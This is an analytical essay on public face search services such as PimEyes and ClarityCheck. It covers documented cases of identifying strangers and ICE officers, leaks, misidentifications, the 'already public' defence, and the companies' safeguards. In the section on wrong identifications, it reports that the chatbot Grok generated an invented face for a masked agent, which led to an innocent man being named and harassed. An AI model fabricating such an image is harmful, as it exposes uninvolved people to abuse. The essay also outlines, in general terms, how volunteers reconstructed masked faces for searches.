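Some people search for strangers' identities as entertainment. The news report *Too dangerous* (Allyn, 2023) describes TikTok videos, some with many millions of views, that show how PimEyes and other search tools can reveal a stranger's name. One of the videos identified a cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert.

The cameraman was only doing his job at a concert that people filmed. Allyn reports no harm to him, which fits a common pattern in which people make such videos to attract viewers and have no interest in the person they identify. But a video with a million viewers gives the name to people whose intentions are unknown. TikTok bans personal information that could lead to stalking, yet the video was still online when Allyn's article appeared.

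### Rioters and protesters

After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, amateurs tried to identify people in the footage. Vice's *How Normal People Deployed Facial Recognition on Capitol Hill Protesters* found at least seven Twitter users who posted about trying PimEyes. One of them, a Florida man, searched for a still from a video in which an unnamed man admitted entering the building. PimEyes returned photographs of a conservative activist from Albany, New York, and a local news outlet later confirmed that the activist was the man in the video. Another user said he was sending the activist's name to the FBI.

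This case is better documented than any of those involving women, because the picture, the tool and the result are all known and journalists independently confirmed the match. Posting the name was arguably still doxxing, because it exposed him to harm whatever the poster's motive. Conor Nolan, a London photo researcher, told the Post about a similar success, in which one of his first searches led to a suspect's decade-old police photograph. People rarely post about searches that found nobody, so these stories don't show how often the method worked. Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher, worried that untrained searchers would target the wrong people.

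Amateurs could do something similar without PimEyes. One data scientist told the Post that he had used free software to extract and group faces from more than 40,000 videos on the social network Parler, and to map where the videos had been filmed. He said this was a demonstration, and it is the closest thing to mass tracking that a private person has described.

Government use of such tools on protesters is better documented than private use. The Russian authorities use NtechLab's software to follow opposition activists through Moscow's cameras, according to the Post's article in the AI Incident Database. In the United States, activists told NPR (2026) that federal immigration officers had photographed their faces, called them by name or led them to their homes. POGO warns that private people could do the same to union organisers or people attending Alcoholics Anonymous, though this is still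 a prediction.

### Searches for children

The evidence about children comes mostly from company figures and a leak. Giorgi Gobronidze, PimEyes' chief executive, told Allyn that the service's detection tools had intercepted a few hundred cases of misuse, such as stalking or searching for children. He did not say how many concerned children. His statement is stronger evidence than an outsider's allegation because the company was describing its own customers, but nobody outside the company could check it.

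The security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found 9,042,977 image files from ClarityCheck exposed in a database that required no password, in folders labelled "faces" and "profiles". ClarityCheck is a US-registered service that invites customers to identify anyone in a photo, though it says it does not use face recognition. The limited sample Fowler viewed included images of children and teenagers. 9to5Mac quotes him as saying that many of the pictures may have come from other people's private profiles, dating apps or screenshots.

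ClarityCheck asks users to confirm that they own the picture, appear in it or otherwise have the right to upload it, according to *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (Arntz, 2026). The company said the images were not public because seeing one required an unlisted address, but Fowler had found the addresses in the website's code. The company closed the database only after Wired journalists contacted it in July 2026.

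The leak is direct evidence of what the service stored, and it suggests that many customers search for other people, but it does not reveal why. A father checking whether a stranger has reused his daughter's picture could upload the same file as a stranger trying to find her.

### The ICE List

The ICE List is a website that names US immigration officers, many of whom wear masks during raids. Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, founded it in June 2025. Its use of face search has become controversial in American politics.

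Politico reported in August 2025 that Skinner's group had used PimEyes to identify at least 20 officers by name and photograph, according to a letter to the company from Blackburn (2025), a Republican senator. Skinner said the method worked if at least 35% of the face was visible. The site didn't publish addresses, but he acknowledged that a name is enough to find personal information about someone online.

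In *Reverse Palantir*, Manríquez (2026) interviewed Skinner and describes the process in more detail. The group takes a still of a masked officer from a video of a raid. Software run by a partner organisation generates an approximation of the whole face. Volunteers search for that face on services like PimEyes and follow the results, which often include LinkedIn profiles and other public records.

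The original image doesn't show the officer's nose and mouth, so the software generates plausible ones. Only the visible part of the face, such as the eyes and brow, contains information about the officer's identity. The generated features may still help the search, because they make the picture look more like the unmasked faces on which developers usually train face recognition. But two officers with similar eyes might get similar reconstructions, and a search could match either of them to the wrong person.

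In Biometric Update's *Pimeyes responds to US senator’s claims of enabling ICE doxing*, Gobronidze says that PimEyes doesn't reconstruct hidden parts of a face and that its accuracy typically falls when much of the face is covered. His statement is compatible with Skinner's account, in which other software removes the mask before PimEyes receives the picture. Biometric Update found no publicly documented, independently verified example of PimEyes identifying a federal officer in the way the senator alleged.

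To verify an identification, somebody outside the group would have to see the search result and confirm by other means that the named person was the officer in the video. Skinner's description is reasonable evidence that his volunteers use face search, so that part of the case counts as reporting. The claim that the searches named the right officers remains an allegation. Skinner also has a reason to exaggerate, since officers who believe that masks don't work may behave differently. Blackburn, who wants a law against publishing officers' names, and PimEyes, which wants to avoid blame, have interests of their own.

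Most of the names on the list seem to have come from elsewhere. Two later accounts describe the list's growth. One is Wired's January 2026 analysis of the site's pages, quoted in Raw Story's *ICE agents out themselves on LinkedIn as Kristi Noem threatens prosecutions* (2026). The other is Costa's *ICE List Confirms the Identities of 5,000 Immigration Agents* (2026), written for the project's own news outlet.

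| Date | Size | Stated source of the names |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | At least 20 officers | PimEyes searches (Blackburn, citing Politico) |
| January 2026 | 1,580 pages | Nearly 90% mention LinkedIn (Raw Story, citing Wired) |
| January 2026 | About 2,000 names, before a leak | Tips, public profiles and face search (Manríquez) |
| November 2026 | 5,000 confirmed officers | Growth mainly from the leak (Costa) |

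A Department of Homeland Security employee leaked the details of about 4,500 people to Skinner after an immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. The group evidently added them in stages, because Costa reports that the record more than doubled in three weeks in the autumn. Volunteers also supplied names. Hotel staff sent guest lists, and baristas photographed the names on officers' coffee cups.

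The LinkedIn figure doesn't show how often volunteers used face search. One volunteer might have identified an officer with PimEyes and then cited his LinkedIn profile, while another might have searched LinkedIn for people who listed the agency as their employer. Ara's newspaper profile *The activist who exposed US immigration agents* credits Skinner with using artificial intelligence to expose a hundred agents. If that is right, and the number has not grown much since, it amounts to 5% of the names before the leak and 2% of those in November 2026.

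The list contains errors. Wired found that some links did not support the site's claims, and noted that someone listed as "active" might have a LinkedIn profile describing them as a former legal adviser to the agency. The site warns that errors may occur.

Skinner wants communities to use the list to refuse officers service and hopes courts will eventually use it too. Blackburn's letter cites a rise of nearly 700% in assaults on immigration officers, but that figure covers the whole agency and does not link any assault to the list. After Skinner announced that he would publish the leaked names, an attack flooded the site with traffic and took it offline for several days. By February 2026, he had met no legal resistance in the Netherlands.

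### People wrongly identified

The Minneapolis shooting also produced the clearest case of an amateur search going wrong. Videos showed the agent in a mask, and X users asked the site's chatbot, Grok, to remove it. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that Grok generated a face. People shared the pictures as real and attached a name to them.

The name belonged to the owner of a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, who resembled the AI-generated face. He told Tuquero (2026), for *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, that he had never been to Minnesota. He also told a local newspaper that he had 20 inches of hair. Messages flooded his Facebook account, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good*. Meta then removed the account and quickly rejected his appeal.

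News outlets reported the misidentification, but nobody has shown that face search was involved. Gizmodo suggests that the name may have come from the chief executive of a Minneapolis newspaper, who has the same name. Users may have started with the name and found a man whose face seemed to fit. A face search on the invented picture could easily have made matters worse by returning more lookalikes.

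News organisations identified the agent from a federal court filing. Officials had said publicly that a car had dragged him the previous June, and the filing named the officer in such an incident. The Grok users had no comparable source to check their guess against.

After the 2019 Easter bombings, the Sri Lankan authorities made a similar mistake with worse results. They put an American college student on their public list of suspects because of a false face match, and she received many death threats. POGO, which describes the case, does not say which software they used, so the case is evidence about face recognition but not about commercial search engines.

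In both cases the harm came mainly from publication. If the authorities in Sri Lanka had treated the match as a lead and checked it, the student might never have heard of it. An unpublished wrong match can still hurt someone, for instance if a stalker goes to the wrong house, but the person living there would have little reason to suspect a search engine.

### Why so few cases are known

People cannot see when a stranger has searched for them. Complaints appear to be rare, judging by PimEyes' enforcement figures. The company told Blackburn that it took 14,424 enforcement actions between January 1 and November 1, 2025. Only 0.08% of them, or about 12, followed a report from outside the company.

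The rest came from PimEyes' own detection, which looks for signals such as automated searching and coordinated misuse. A man who looks up a former girlfriend once may give none of these signals. PimEyes also doesn't record whom a blocked user was searching for, and it says it couldn't tell police officers from anyone else. In September 2025, Biometric Update reported that the company had blocked more than 150 accounts since June, whereas the November letter to Blackburn gave 6,998 blocked accounts for the ten months. The two figures probably count different things.

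Even when a case reaches the police, they may never learn or record which tool the stalker used. A British man who stalked more than 100 people had spreadsheets listing 191 names, with addresses, birth dates, phone numbers, relatives and social media accounts. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Stalker who targeted more than 100 victims over social media jailed* says that he "had researched" this information, almost the same words that the Batavia police used. Either man might or might not have used image search. The police had more reason to prove that the British man harassed his victims than to prove how he found them.

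He may not have needed image search to find an address. Komando reports that people-search sites sell a person's address, phone number and information about relatives for as little as $0.95, though a company that removes people from such sites sponsors her page. A US consumer agency proposed restricting these sales, citing a murder in which the killer had bought the victim's home address, but the government withdrew the proposal in 2025. The gunman who shot two Minnesota state lawmakers that year also got home addresses from personal information websites, according to Biometric Update.

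Leaks can expose far more people at once than image search. 404 Media's *Hackers Dox Hundreds of DHS, ICE, FBI, and DOJ Officials* describes a group that posted officials' names and personal information, but gives no sign that the group used image search. Leaked data was also a common source of addresses in Zhan and colleagues' interviews. A former partner or classmate already knows the target's name, so they don't need image search to find it.

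Public registers of AI harms are a poor guide to the number of victims, since they count articles more than people. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Post's article, although the article describes 4chan threads that involved many women. An automated register can also overcount. OECD's *AI-Powered PimEyes Raises Privacy and Stalking Concerns with Facial Recognition Search*, which includes an explanation written by AI, classes PimEyes as an incident because people had found pictures of themselves and objected to the loss of privacy, but it names no case of stalking.

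Some invented figures show how much could go unrecorded. Suppose people make 10,000 searches a year to harass or stalk someone. In 10% of them the victim later notices harassment, and 30% of those victims go to the police. The police learn about the search in 10% of the reported cases, and a public document or news story names the tool in 20% of those. Then

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 6

If there were 10,000 such searches a year, about six cases would be expected to become public, but most of the six might sit in court files that nobody has looked through, and journalists might miss them. If there were only 100 searches, the expected number would be 0.06, or about one case every 17 years. A researcher who found no cases in a given year therefore could not confidently rule out either figure.

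## Does searching public photos add harm of its own?

Face search companies respond to the cases of women and officers identified from photographs by saying that their software only finds pages anyone could already open. They argue that a stalker therefore gains little from it and is solely to blame. If they are right, safeguards on these services would prevent very little harm, however many cases are found.

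Gobronidze, the chief executive of PimEyes, has made the argument most fully. Part of it appears in *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, a 2022 interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. The rest comes from two letters he sent Senator Blackburn in September and November 2025, which Biometric Update quotes at length. It has four premises:

1. The pages are already public, because PimEyes indexes only the open web and nothing behind a login.
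2. The engine returns links. It accepts no names as queries and attaches no names or addresses to its results.
3. The user chooses the misuse, and a gunmaker isn't guilty of a murder that somebody else commits with the gun.
4. Other routes would remain. Someone with a photograph could still turn to data brokers, social media and public archives.

He concluded that the main danger to officers comes from people publishing and republishing their personal details.

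In her reply of 31 October, Blackburn (2025) accepted the first premise, that PimEyes does not create the content it indexes and that the content is already accessible. But she held the company responsible for its part in "discovering, recovering, concentrating, and linking information once scattered". The two disagree about whether finding and connecting public material can do harm that the material itself did not.

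### Public but hard to find

Anyone can view a running club's online gallery of 400 uncaptioned race photographs. But before face search, a stranger with a snapshot of one runner had to guess which club to check and then look through all 400 pictures. That difficulty protected most people in such galleries.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave this kind of protection some legal weight in 1989, in *Reporters Committee*. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of a man whose company had defence contracts, and the FBI refused. The journalists argued that he had almost no privacy left to protect, because any arrests and convictions in the file were already public. The Court disagreed, seeing a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. The government called what the man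 stood to lose "practical obscurity".

The Court reasoned that the government's spending on compiling these files showed that the individual items were not freely available. The same reasoning applies to face search, since nobody would pay PimEyes to find pages that were easy to find. Gobronidze estimated in the 2022 interview that about 150 customers were paying for the top plan, then about €370 a month. Yet he went on to say that stalkers don't buy it because no one would pay that much for publicly available information.

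The ruling has limits as a precedent because the Court was interpreting the Freedom of Information Act, and it noted that whether someone could sue for invasion of privacy is a different question. The ruling let the government withhold a compilation but did not forbid a private company to build one.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls the underlying problem aggregation, in which scraps of information that reveal little separately combine into a portrait of a person (quoted in Open Rights Group, *A Taxonomy of Privacy*). In *Against Privacy Essentialism* (2026), Solove finds the same idea in a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that people keep some constitutional protection against the police collecting long records of their movements, even movements in public.

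Face search does more than gather public photos, because the match itself is new information. When FindFace users identified porn performers, for instance, they may have linked two sets of a woman's public pictures that no page had connected. False matches are an even clearer example, because they suggest things about people that no website had. Star Tribune's *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* reports that when the New York Times tested PimEyes on its own journalists, the wrong results for women often came from pornography sites, which falsely suggested that the journalists were porn performers.

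The uploaded picture may not be public either. Somebody may have taken it secretly on a train, for example. The lookup service ClarityCheck promised a "private and secure" search but left nine million image files exposed (Bada, 2026, *9 millions de photos exposées*). A search can therefore put a private picture into a new collection that may leak, and the person in the picture often isn't the customer.

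Gobronidze raised a fair objection when he asked netzpolitik.org whether everyone should have to give permission before someone googles them. Ordinary search engines and phone books also gather scattered information, and a theory that condemns them all is not much use. The scholars María Angel and Ryan Calo similarly argue that Solove's approach has no clear test for what counts as a privacy problem. Solove replies that defining the limits of privacy matters less than asking what problems a particular practice causes. On that approach, face search differs from name search because people who search for a name already know it, often because its owner told them, while any stranger on the same bus can see a face.

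Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared. A hospital posts a nurse's photograph and name so that patients know who is treating them. If a man photographs her on the bus and searches for her face, the same picture and name reach a different recipient on terms that neither she nor the hospital chose, which can be wrong even though the information was not secret.

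A provider could argue that expectations have changed and that people who post pictures now should expect face search, but the nurse and the runner didn't post their own pictures. Gobronidze came close to this argument when he said that parents "should be more responsible", as quoted in *The Intercept*'s *Facial Recognition Search Engine Pulls Up “Potentially Explicit” Photos of Kids*. Solove and Hartzog (2025), in *The Great Scrape*, also point out that "public" sometimes just means "not private". A company that uses the word in that sense assumes that the photos aren't private, which is the point in dispute.

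### Links and names

The second premise accurately describes the product but proves little. A searcher who has only a photograph cannot look the person up by name until something links the picture to a web page. Blackburn called such platforms "vital links in the chain of potential harm", which seems right when the searcher is a stranger, but not when the searcher is a former partner who already knows the name.

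In her letter of 17 September, Blackburn also raised the alerts that tell subscribers when a new picture of a face appears, which a stalker could use as easily as the person pictured. Gobronidze answered that alerts contain no location data. The linked page may reveal the location, though, and without an alert a stalker would have to keep searching for new pictures.

### The gunmaker comparison

PimEyes runs every search on its own computers, starting from a picture it can inspect. It can refuse a search, and it does block some accounts. A gunmaker is absent when somebody fires the gun, so the company is more like a private detective who takes each job separately, though a detective can ask why the client wants the search.

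In the same answer as the gun comparison, Gobronidze also accepted that minimising the risks is the company's responsibility. A stalker can deserve most of the blame while the company deserves some, so the useful question is how much care the company owes. Blackburn objected that PimEyes puts the burden on users by making them agree to search only for themselves. Its terms, as she quoted them in 2025, strictly prohibit searches for other people. Yet in 2022 Gobronidze said that the company did not check whether customers had their friends' permission, and that looking up a neighbour was "not a problem". He had a reasonable motive for not checking, since verifying identities would mean collecting much more data about customers. But without checks, the rule is poor evidence of how customers behave.

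He also said there were "zero cases" of crimes committed through PimEyes, because the company would disclose what it knew if the police asked. This shows only that the police had not asked, which could be true even if crimes had occurred.

### With or without PimEyes

The fourth premise is that a stalker will stalk "with or without PimEyes" and that copies would remain if the company closed.

The second claim may well be true, but it defends a single company rather than face search in general. If there are nine services, each can truthfully say that its own closure would change little because customers could use the other eight. Together, though, the nine might account for nearly every stranger whom customers identify.

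The first claim does not fit well with what PimEyes has done. The company put its results behind a paywall and dropped social media, and Gobronidze said that losing customers this way was acceptable to him because the service became "less attractive to some type of audience". Evidently some people would not go on regardless. PimEyes also blocked Iran because the government might use the service to pursue dissidents. A government has many other ways of finding people, so the block makes sense only if face search adds something to them.

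### Uses that depend on finding people

The benefits and harms of face search come from the same ability to find what would otherwise stay hidden. If a company claims that its search greatly improves a victim's chances of finding stolen pictures of herself, it can't easily argue that the search barely improves a stranger's chances of finding her.

The benefits are substantial if PimEyes's figures are right. The company says it handled nearly 582,000 takedown requests in the first part of 2025 and got the images deleted in 58% of them, according to Biometric Update (2025). The same article reports an average of about 390 deletion requests a day, or about 80,000 over seven months. The totals may differ because one customer's request can cover several pages.

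Journalists also have good reasons to use these tools, which Silverman describes as a core part of many investigators' work. GIJN says face recognition helped Bellingcat identify separatists linked to the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine. American and British media had described a man in a photograph as a retired Russian general called back to fight. Fact-checkers at the Belgian magazine *Knack* searched for his face on PimEyes and found nothing, but the service identified two other people in the picture. Further work showed the man was a former border guard. Gobronidze told Blackburn that PimEyes had helped document war crimes in Ukraine and locate trafficking victims. Clearview AI has promoted the Ukrainian government's use of its software to identify the dead and reunite families, according to Biometric Update.

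Nearly all of this work involves searching for other people. Unless PimEyes grants exceptions, its chief executive is defending the service by citing uses that its own terms prohibit.

### Four hard cases

A protester in a newspaper photograph chose to appear in public and probably wanted the crowd to be noticed. If the caption gives no names, readers learn only that people protested, but her employer can use face search to learn that she was one of them. Solove argues that surveillance, in public or in private, discourages lawful activity and gives watchers power they can abuse. But amateurs also used face search to identify a man who admitted entering the US Capitol during the riot, and many people would approve of that. Both pictures were public, but the cases differ in what each person did and who was looking, which the photographs may not show.

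The 1989 ruling supports arguments both for and against naming police officers on duty. The Court said that the Freedom of Information Act exists to show citizens what their government is doing, which includes how officers behave on duty. But it also thought names were often unnecessary for this. The names of disciplined cadets, for instance, revealed nothing about how a military academy ran its honour code. A video of a raid can show how an agency behaves without naming anyone, but someone with a complaint against a masked officer needs to know who it was. Face search may find the officer's wedding pictures as well as the name. Blackburn's bill would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation. Critics, including the press group that lost the 1989 case, warn that the bill could discourage journalism. Blackburn accepts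 face search in "the carefully trained hands of law enforcement", although the police also link scattered information when they use it.

Victims of intimate-image abuse have the best claim to use PimEyes. Gobronidze said in 2022 that about 90% of the company's 10,000 takedowns involved such pictures. But one customer told the New York Times that he used the site to look for explicit photos of his Facebook friends. CPO Magazine describes a woman who found pictures from a 2005 shoot that she believed had disappeared from the web. The site initially appeared to steer her towards a plan costing $89.99 to $299.99 a month to remove them from its results. She learned from the search that the pictures were still online, but the service also newly exposed her, because anyone with her photograph could have found them too. Letting people search only for their own verified faces would keep most of the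 benefit, though it would block some well-meant searches, such as one by a husband trying to remove pictures of his wife that had leaked from his laptop.

Someone checking a dating profile wants to know whether the person is real. FaceCheck.ID advertises this use on a page that also invites customers to "find anyone online". If the profile is fake, a search may show the pictures under another name. If it is genuine, the search may reveal a surname and workplace that the person meant to share only after a few dates, if at all. A woman worried about her safety and a man planning to turn up at her office would run the same search. A service could protect the woman almost as well by reporting only whether the pictures appear under a different name.

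### How much easier it becomes

A link between two identities, or a false match, can be harmful even if every page involved was public. Whether a face template harms someone nobody ever searches for depends on what counts as harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the Supreme Court would not let people sue over credit files that wrongly labelled them as possible terrorists if nobody had received the files. By that reasoning, a template that never appears in anyone's results would presumably harm nobody. Solove thinks the Court overlooked real harms, including the distress of being labelled a possible terrorist.

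How much harm face search adds is an empirical question. If N₀ people would try to identify a stranger without it and succeed with probability p₀, and N₁ and p₁ are the figures with it, then

added identifications = N₁p₁ − N₀p₀

The phrase "with or without PimEyes" implies that N₁ equals N₀ and that p₁ is barely higher than p₀. That may be nearly true of determined stalkers. In a hypothetical group of ten who would all try either way, face search might raise the number who succeed from four to five. But among 1,000 people who are merely curious, 20 might try without face search and two succeed, while 300 might try with it and 150 succeed. Across both groups, face search would raise the number of identifications from 6 to 155.

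In this invented example, suppose all the determined searchers who succeed go on to harass the person, but only 1% of the curious ones do. Identifications then increase about 26-fold, while the number of people harassed rises by about 60%, from about 4 to 6.5. Blackburn could cite the increase in identifications and Gobronidze the smaller increase in harassment, but Gobronidze would still have to explain why more people were harassed.

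Neither Blackburn's letters nor the passages that Biometric Update quotes from Gobronidze's contain estimates of these quantities. An experiment could measure the success rates by giving two groups photographs of consenting strangers and letting only one group use face search. It would reveal much less about N₁ and N₀, because the volunteers would be searching by agreement, and N₁ and N₀ depend on how many people would search for a stranger on a whim.

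## Safeguards at services open to anyone

If face search adds harm mainly by letting merely curious people identify strangers, even a small obstacle could prevent many searches. The open services have introduced several. But unlike Clearview AI, which sells only to selected customers, they usually know nothing about the person searching. They can't easily distinguish a man looking for a woman he saw on a train from a woman looking for stolen photos of herself, because both upload the same sort of picture.

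### The self-search rule

A self-search rule allows customers to search only for their own face. PimEyes used to advertise that people could search with anyone's face, according to ID Tech Wire, and only later told them to use images of themselves. In 2023, Allyn reported that customers could search for themselves or for people who had consented. The terms that Blackburn quoted in 2025 prohibit "any search pertaining to other individuals" and describe a breach as "tantamount to violating the law".

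In 2022 PimEyes required customers to tick a box asserting that the face was their own, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the Star Tribune. On its current home page, the company tells visitors that they agree to its terms by searching. Neither step verifies that people are searching for their own face. PimEyes told CNN that searches for Capitol rioters broke its rules, but that it couldn't prevent them because it can't verify who is searching for a given face (ABC17 News' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool — and that's a problem*).

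Outsiders who searched for other people met no obstacle. The Times searched for a dozen of its journalists, and prosecutors in Cook County, Illinois, searched for four local residents. The journalists had consented, but PimEyes could not have known that.

The company has also been inconsistent about whether it wants customers to follow the rule. Gobronidze told the Times that he approved of investigative journalists using the service and of its role in identifying the Capitol rioters. The home page promotes the service to lawyers, private investigators and security teams, who mostly need to search for other people.

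The rule still has some use because it lets the company close an account without proving that the customer harmed anyone. Gobronidze told Biometric Update that attempts to circumvent the rule are among the signals that lead to warnings and suspensions, but he didn't explain how PimEyes detects them. PimEyes could compare the embeddings of all the pictures a customer uploads. The embeddings would be close together if the customer searched only for herself, while a customer who uploaded forty different faces would be breaking the rule. This method would miss anyone who searched for one stranger once. It would also require PimEyes to keep the embeddings, and the company says it discards uploaded pictures after returning the results.

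To enforce the rule properly, a service would have to ask for a live selfie before each search and refuse to search if it didn't match the uploaded face. The check compares only two faces, so even with a false match rate of one in 10,000, a rate too high to be useful in a web-scale search, it would block all but one in 10,000 attempts to search for a random stranger. Nissenbaum told the Times that the tick box was "absurd" unless searchers also had to provide identification. As Blackburn pointed out, PimEyes already asks for a selfie and an identity document from people who want to leave its results, so it has much of the procedure in place.

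Besides blocking some well-meant searches, verification would require every customer to give a face search company a fresh picture of themselves, and the check would sometimes reject the right person. The company would also lose whatever it earns from searches for other people.

### Payment and identity

Payment is the obstacle most customers notice. In 2023, PimEyes customers needed a subscription to follow the links to the pages behind their matches, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children's faces* (2023). Someone who hadn't paid could see that a stranger's face appeared online but couldn't see, for example, the workplace page that gave her name.

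Charging for the links probably deters many people who are only mildly curious, although nobody has published an estimate of how many. It limits paying customers much less. The basic plan allows 75 searches a day, so at the German price of €32.90 a month, each search can cost as little as 1.5 cents. The subscribers who offered to look up women's faces for other 4chan members therefore had little financial reason to turn down requests.

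Subscribers also skip the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from automated programs. PimEyes lists this as a benefit of every paid plan. The company can presumably drop the puzzle because it limits most subscribers' searches in other ways.

A card payment leaves a record that could help the police trace a customer. But the police would have to know which service the customer used, and a victim probably could not tell them. PimEyes does not track the names of people who search, according to ID Tech Wire.

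### Rate limits

Rate limits are meant to stop people from copying the index or identifying large numbers of strangers. PimEyes allows 75 searches a day on its basic plan, 125 on the middle plan and any number on the most expensive. Searching for 500 people photographed at a protest would take seven days on the basic plan and could take one day on the most expensive.

These limits are generous for a service that people are supposed to use only to search for their own faces. A customer might try several photographs of herself on the first day, but after that she would receive alerts about new matches. A limit of five searches a day would inconvenience few such customers, though it would not stop someone with a single photograph of a stranger.

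Gobronidze told the Times in 2022 that he would bar users whose activity was "beyond anything logical", such as more than 1,000 searches in a day. Of the current plans, only the most expensive allows that many. In 2025 he told Blackburn that the company also uses software to detect bots and screens users against sanctions lists.

The company has to rely on software for most of this work. It had about 12 staff in 2023, according to Allyn, and handled about 118,000 searches a day, or nearly 10,000 per employee.

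### PimEyes' enforcement figures

Gobronidze gave Blackburn the most detailed enforcement figures that PimEyes has made public. They cover the period from 1 January to 1 November 2025.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Accounts blocked for breaking the terms | 6,998 |
| Users blocked permanently | 6,575 |
| Searches intercepted as they happened | 7,414 |
| All enforcement actions | 14,424 |
| Share that the company detected itself | 99.92% |
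| Share that outsiders reported | 0.08% |

The blocked accounts and intercepted searches add up to 14,412, 12 short of the total. Twelve actions followed outside reports, so the company seems to have counted those separately. The permanently blocked users are presumably a subset of the blocked accounts.

Gobronidze gave the figure of 118,000 searches a day in a 2023 New York Times article, which Slashdot's *Face Search Engine PimEyes Blocks Searches of Children's Faces* quotes. If the rate was the same in 2025, customers made about 36 million searches in the 304 days, and PimEyes intercepted about one in 4,800.

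This ratio is not a misuse rate, because the 7,414 interceptions include only searches that the company's software recognised as suspicious, and the software may miss one-off searches. Some of the intercepted searches may also have been harmless, such as a mother's search for pictures of her daughter. The number of searches is also uncertain, because it is based on a daily figure from two years earlier.

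PimEyes's figures don't show what share of attempts to identify strangers without consent it stopped. If, for illustration, 1% of searches were such attempts, there would have been about 360,000 of them, and PimEyes would have caught only about 2% even if every interception had stopped one. If the share were one in 4,800, the same number of interceptions could have caught them all.

The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. PimEyes advertises more than 500,000 users. If each has one account, the company blocked about one in 71 of them in ten months, which sounds much worse than one search in 4,800.

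Interceptions have risen sharply, from the few hundred that Gobronidze mentioned to Allyn in October 2023 to 7,414 in ten months of 2025. Misuse may have grown, but the company may also have improved its detection or begun counting things like automated searches, so the increase doesn't show whether the service became safer.

The 99.92% shows only who noticed the cases that led to action, not how much misuse the company catches. Victims rarely know that anyone has searched for them.

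An outside auditor could measure detection directly by running a set of forbidden searches and counting how many the service stopped. Nissenbaum argued that a company offering only self-search would be transparent and accept audits, but the Times found that PimEyes did no audits. Gobronidze has offered Blackburn's staff a live demonstration of the controls. A demonstration could show that the controls work on the examples he chooses, but not how often they fail.

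Blackburn also asked whether PimEyes could flag uniforms or insignia to protect federal officers. Gobronidze replied that automatic suppression makes many mistakes and could censor journalism. He offered instead to remove links immediately, for a limited time, when the company receives a verified request from law enforcement.

### Searches for children's faces

PimEyes began fully blocking searches for children in October 2023. Gobronidze said this had been planned since he acquired the company in 2021, but the block came after the Times published an article on AI-based threats to children. By then the company had banned more than 200 accounts for inappropriate searches of children's faces.

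The software estimates the age of the person in the uploaded picture and refuses the search if that person appears to be a child. Unlike the self-search rule, this check requires only the picture, so the company doesn't have to know who is searching or why.

Gobronidze said the software worked well for children under 14 but had "accuracy issues" with teenagers. Some mistakes are inevitable because a 17-year-old can look much like a 20-year-old. If PimEyes set the cutoff high enough to block nearly all 17-year-olds, it would also block many young adults who wanted to search for photos of themselves.

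The Times tested the block with a picture of well-known twins as child actors. PimEyes refused to search for one twin but accepted the other and returned dozens of childhood photographs of her, with links. One picture is weak evidence of how often the block fails, and the company said it was still improving the system. But the results showed that children's photographs were still in the index.

FaceCheck.ID says it takes the opposite approach and trains its AI not to index children's faces. If that works, no search can return them, whatever picture the customer uploads. But a child may have many pictures online, and the filter has to recognise all of them. If it missed 5% of children's pictures (an invented figure) and one girl had 20 online, the chance that at least one would enter the index is

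1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This assumes that the errors are independent, but the filter might miss nearly every picture of a girl who looks older than she is and none of a girl who looks younger. A service could reduce the risk by using both methods.

Parents had used PimEyes to find pictures of their children that they hadn't known about, but the block now prevents those searches too. The service makes an exception for human rights organisations that work on children's issues.

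### Regional limits

PimEyes limits access by region. It blocked Russia in 2022 in solidarity with Ukraine, and by October 2023 it had blocked 27 countries, including China and Iran, because it feared how their governments might use it. It also said it offered no services in Illinois, where a state law penalises companies that scan residents' faces without consent.

PimEyes's Illinois limit failed an official test. In its privacy policy of 4 April 2023, the company claimed that it did not serve Illinois or its residents and had taken all possible technical measures to block data it could reasonably link to them. Later that month, the Cook County State's Attorney's office opened the service on a computer and a phone in Illinois, searched for three local public figures and one private citizen, and found pictures of all four.

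Both parts of the promise therefore failed, but the second was much harder to keep. A website can estimate where a visitor is connecting from, but it can't easily tell where the people in its index live. If a woman from Chicago appears in photographs of a wedding in Miami, the page may not mention Illinois. PimEyes could exclude every resident only if it knew who the residents were, and it says it doesn't identify people. The company may have improved the access block since 2023.

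When a service blocks a country, pictures of people there can still appear in searches made elsewhere. Other companies may not block the same places. One of the nine services Silverman surveyed was based in Iran, which PimEyes blocks. Köver reports that PimEyes has kept operating in the European Union despite a ban there on some kinds of face database.

### Opting out

An opt-out is a person's request that a service stop showing results for their face. It is the only safeguard here that the person pictured can start, and they have to do nearly all the work.

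PimEyes asks people who want their photographs removed for a selfie and a redacted identity document. Gobronidze says this ensures that only the person in a photograph can have it removed. The company needs some picture to know which results to hide, and without an identity check, anyone could hide another person's results. A Washington Post columnist who used the procedure in 2024 resented having to give a selfie and a copy of a driver's licence to a company they didn't trust, according to Slashdot's *PimEyes 'Made a Public Rolodex of Our Faces'. Should You Opt Out?*. Gobronidze said the company doesn't keep the information. Some privacy experts thought the request was probably legitimate, while others found it absurd.

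In 2024 the Cook County prosecutors found that the opt-out instructions contradicted the privacy policy. The instructions required the name on the document to stay visible, while the policy said to cover everything except the photograph. The prosecutors advised people to follow the policy and hide their names. They could not say whether the contradiction was a mistake or a deceptive practice.

The best-documented test of the opt-out involved the woman who had found explicit pictures from 2005 on PimEyes. She sent the company a photograph of herself as a teenager and a scan of her identity document, and in April 2022 it confirmed that it had removed her potential results. A month later, the Times searched for her face with her permission and got more than 100 results, including the explicit pictures.

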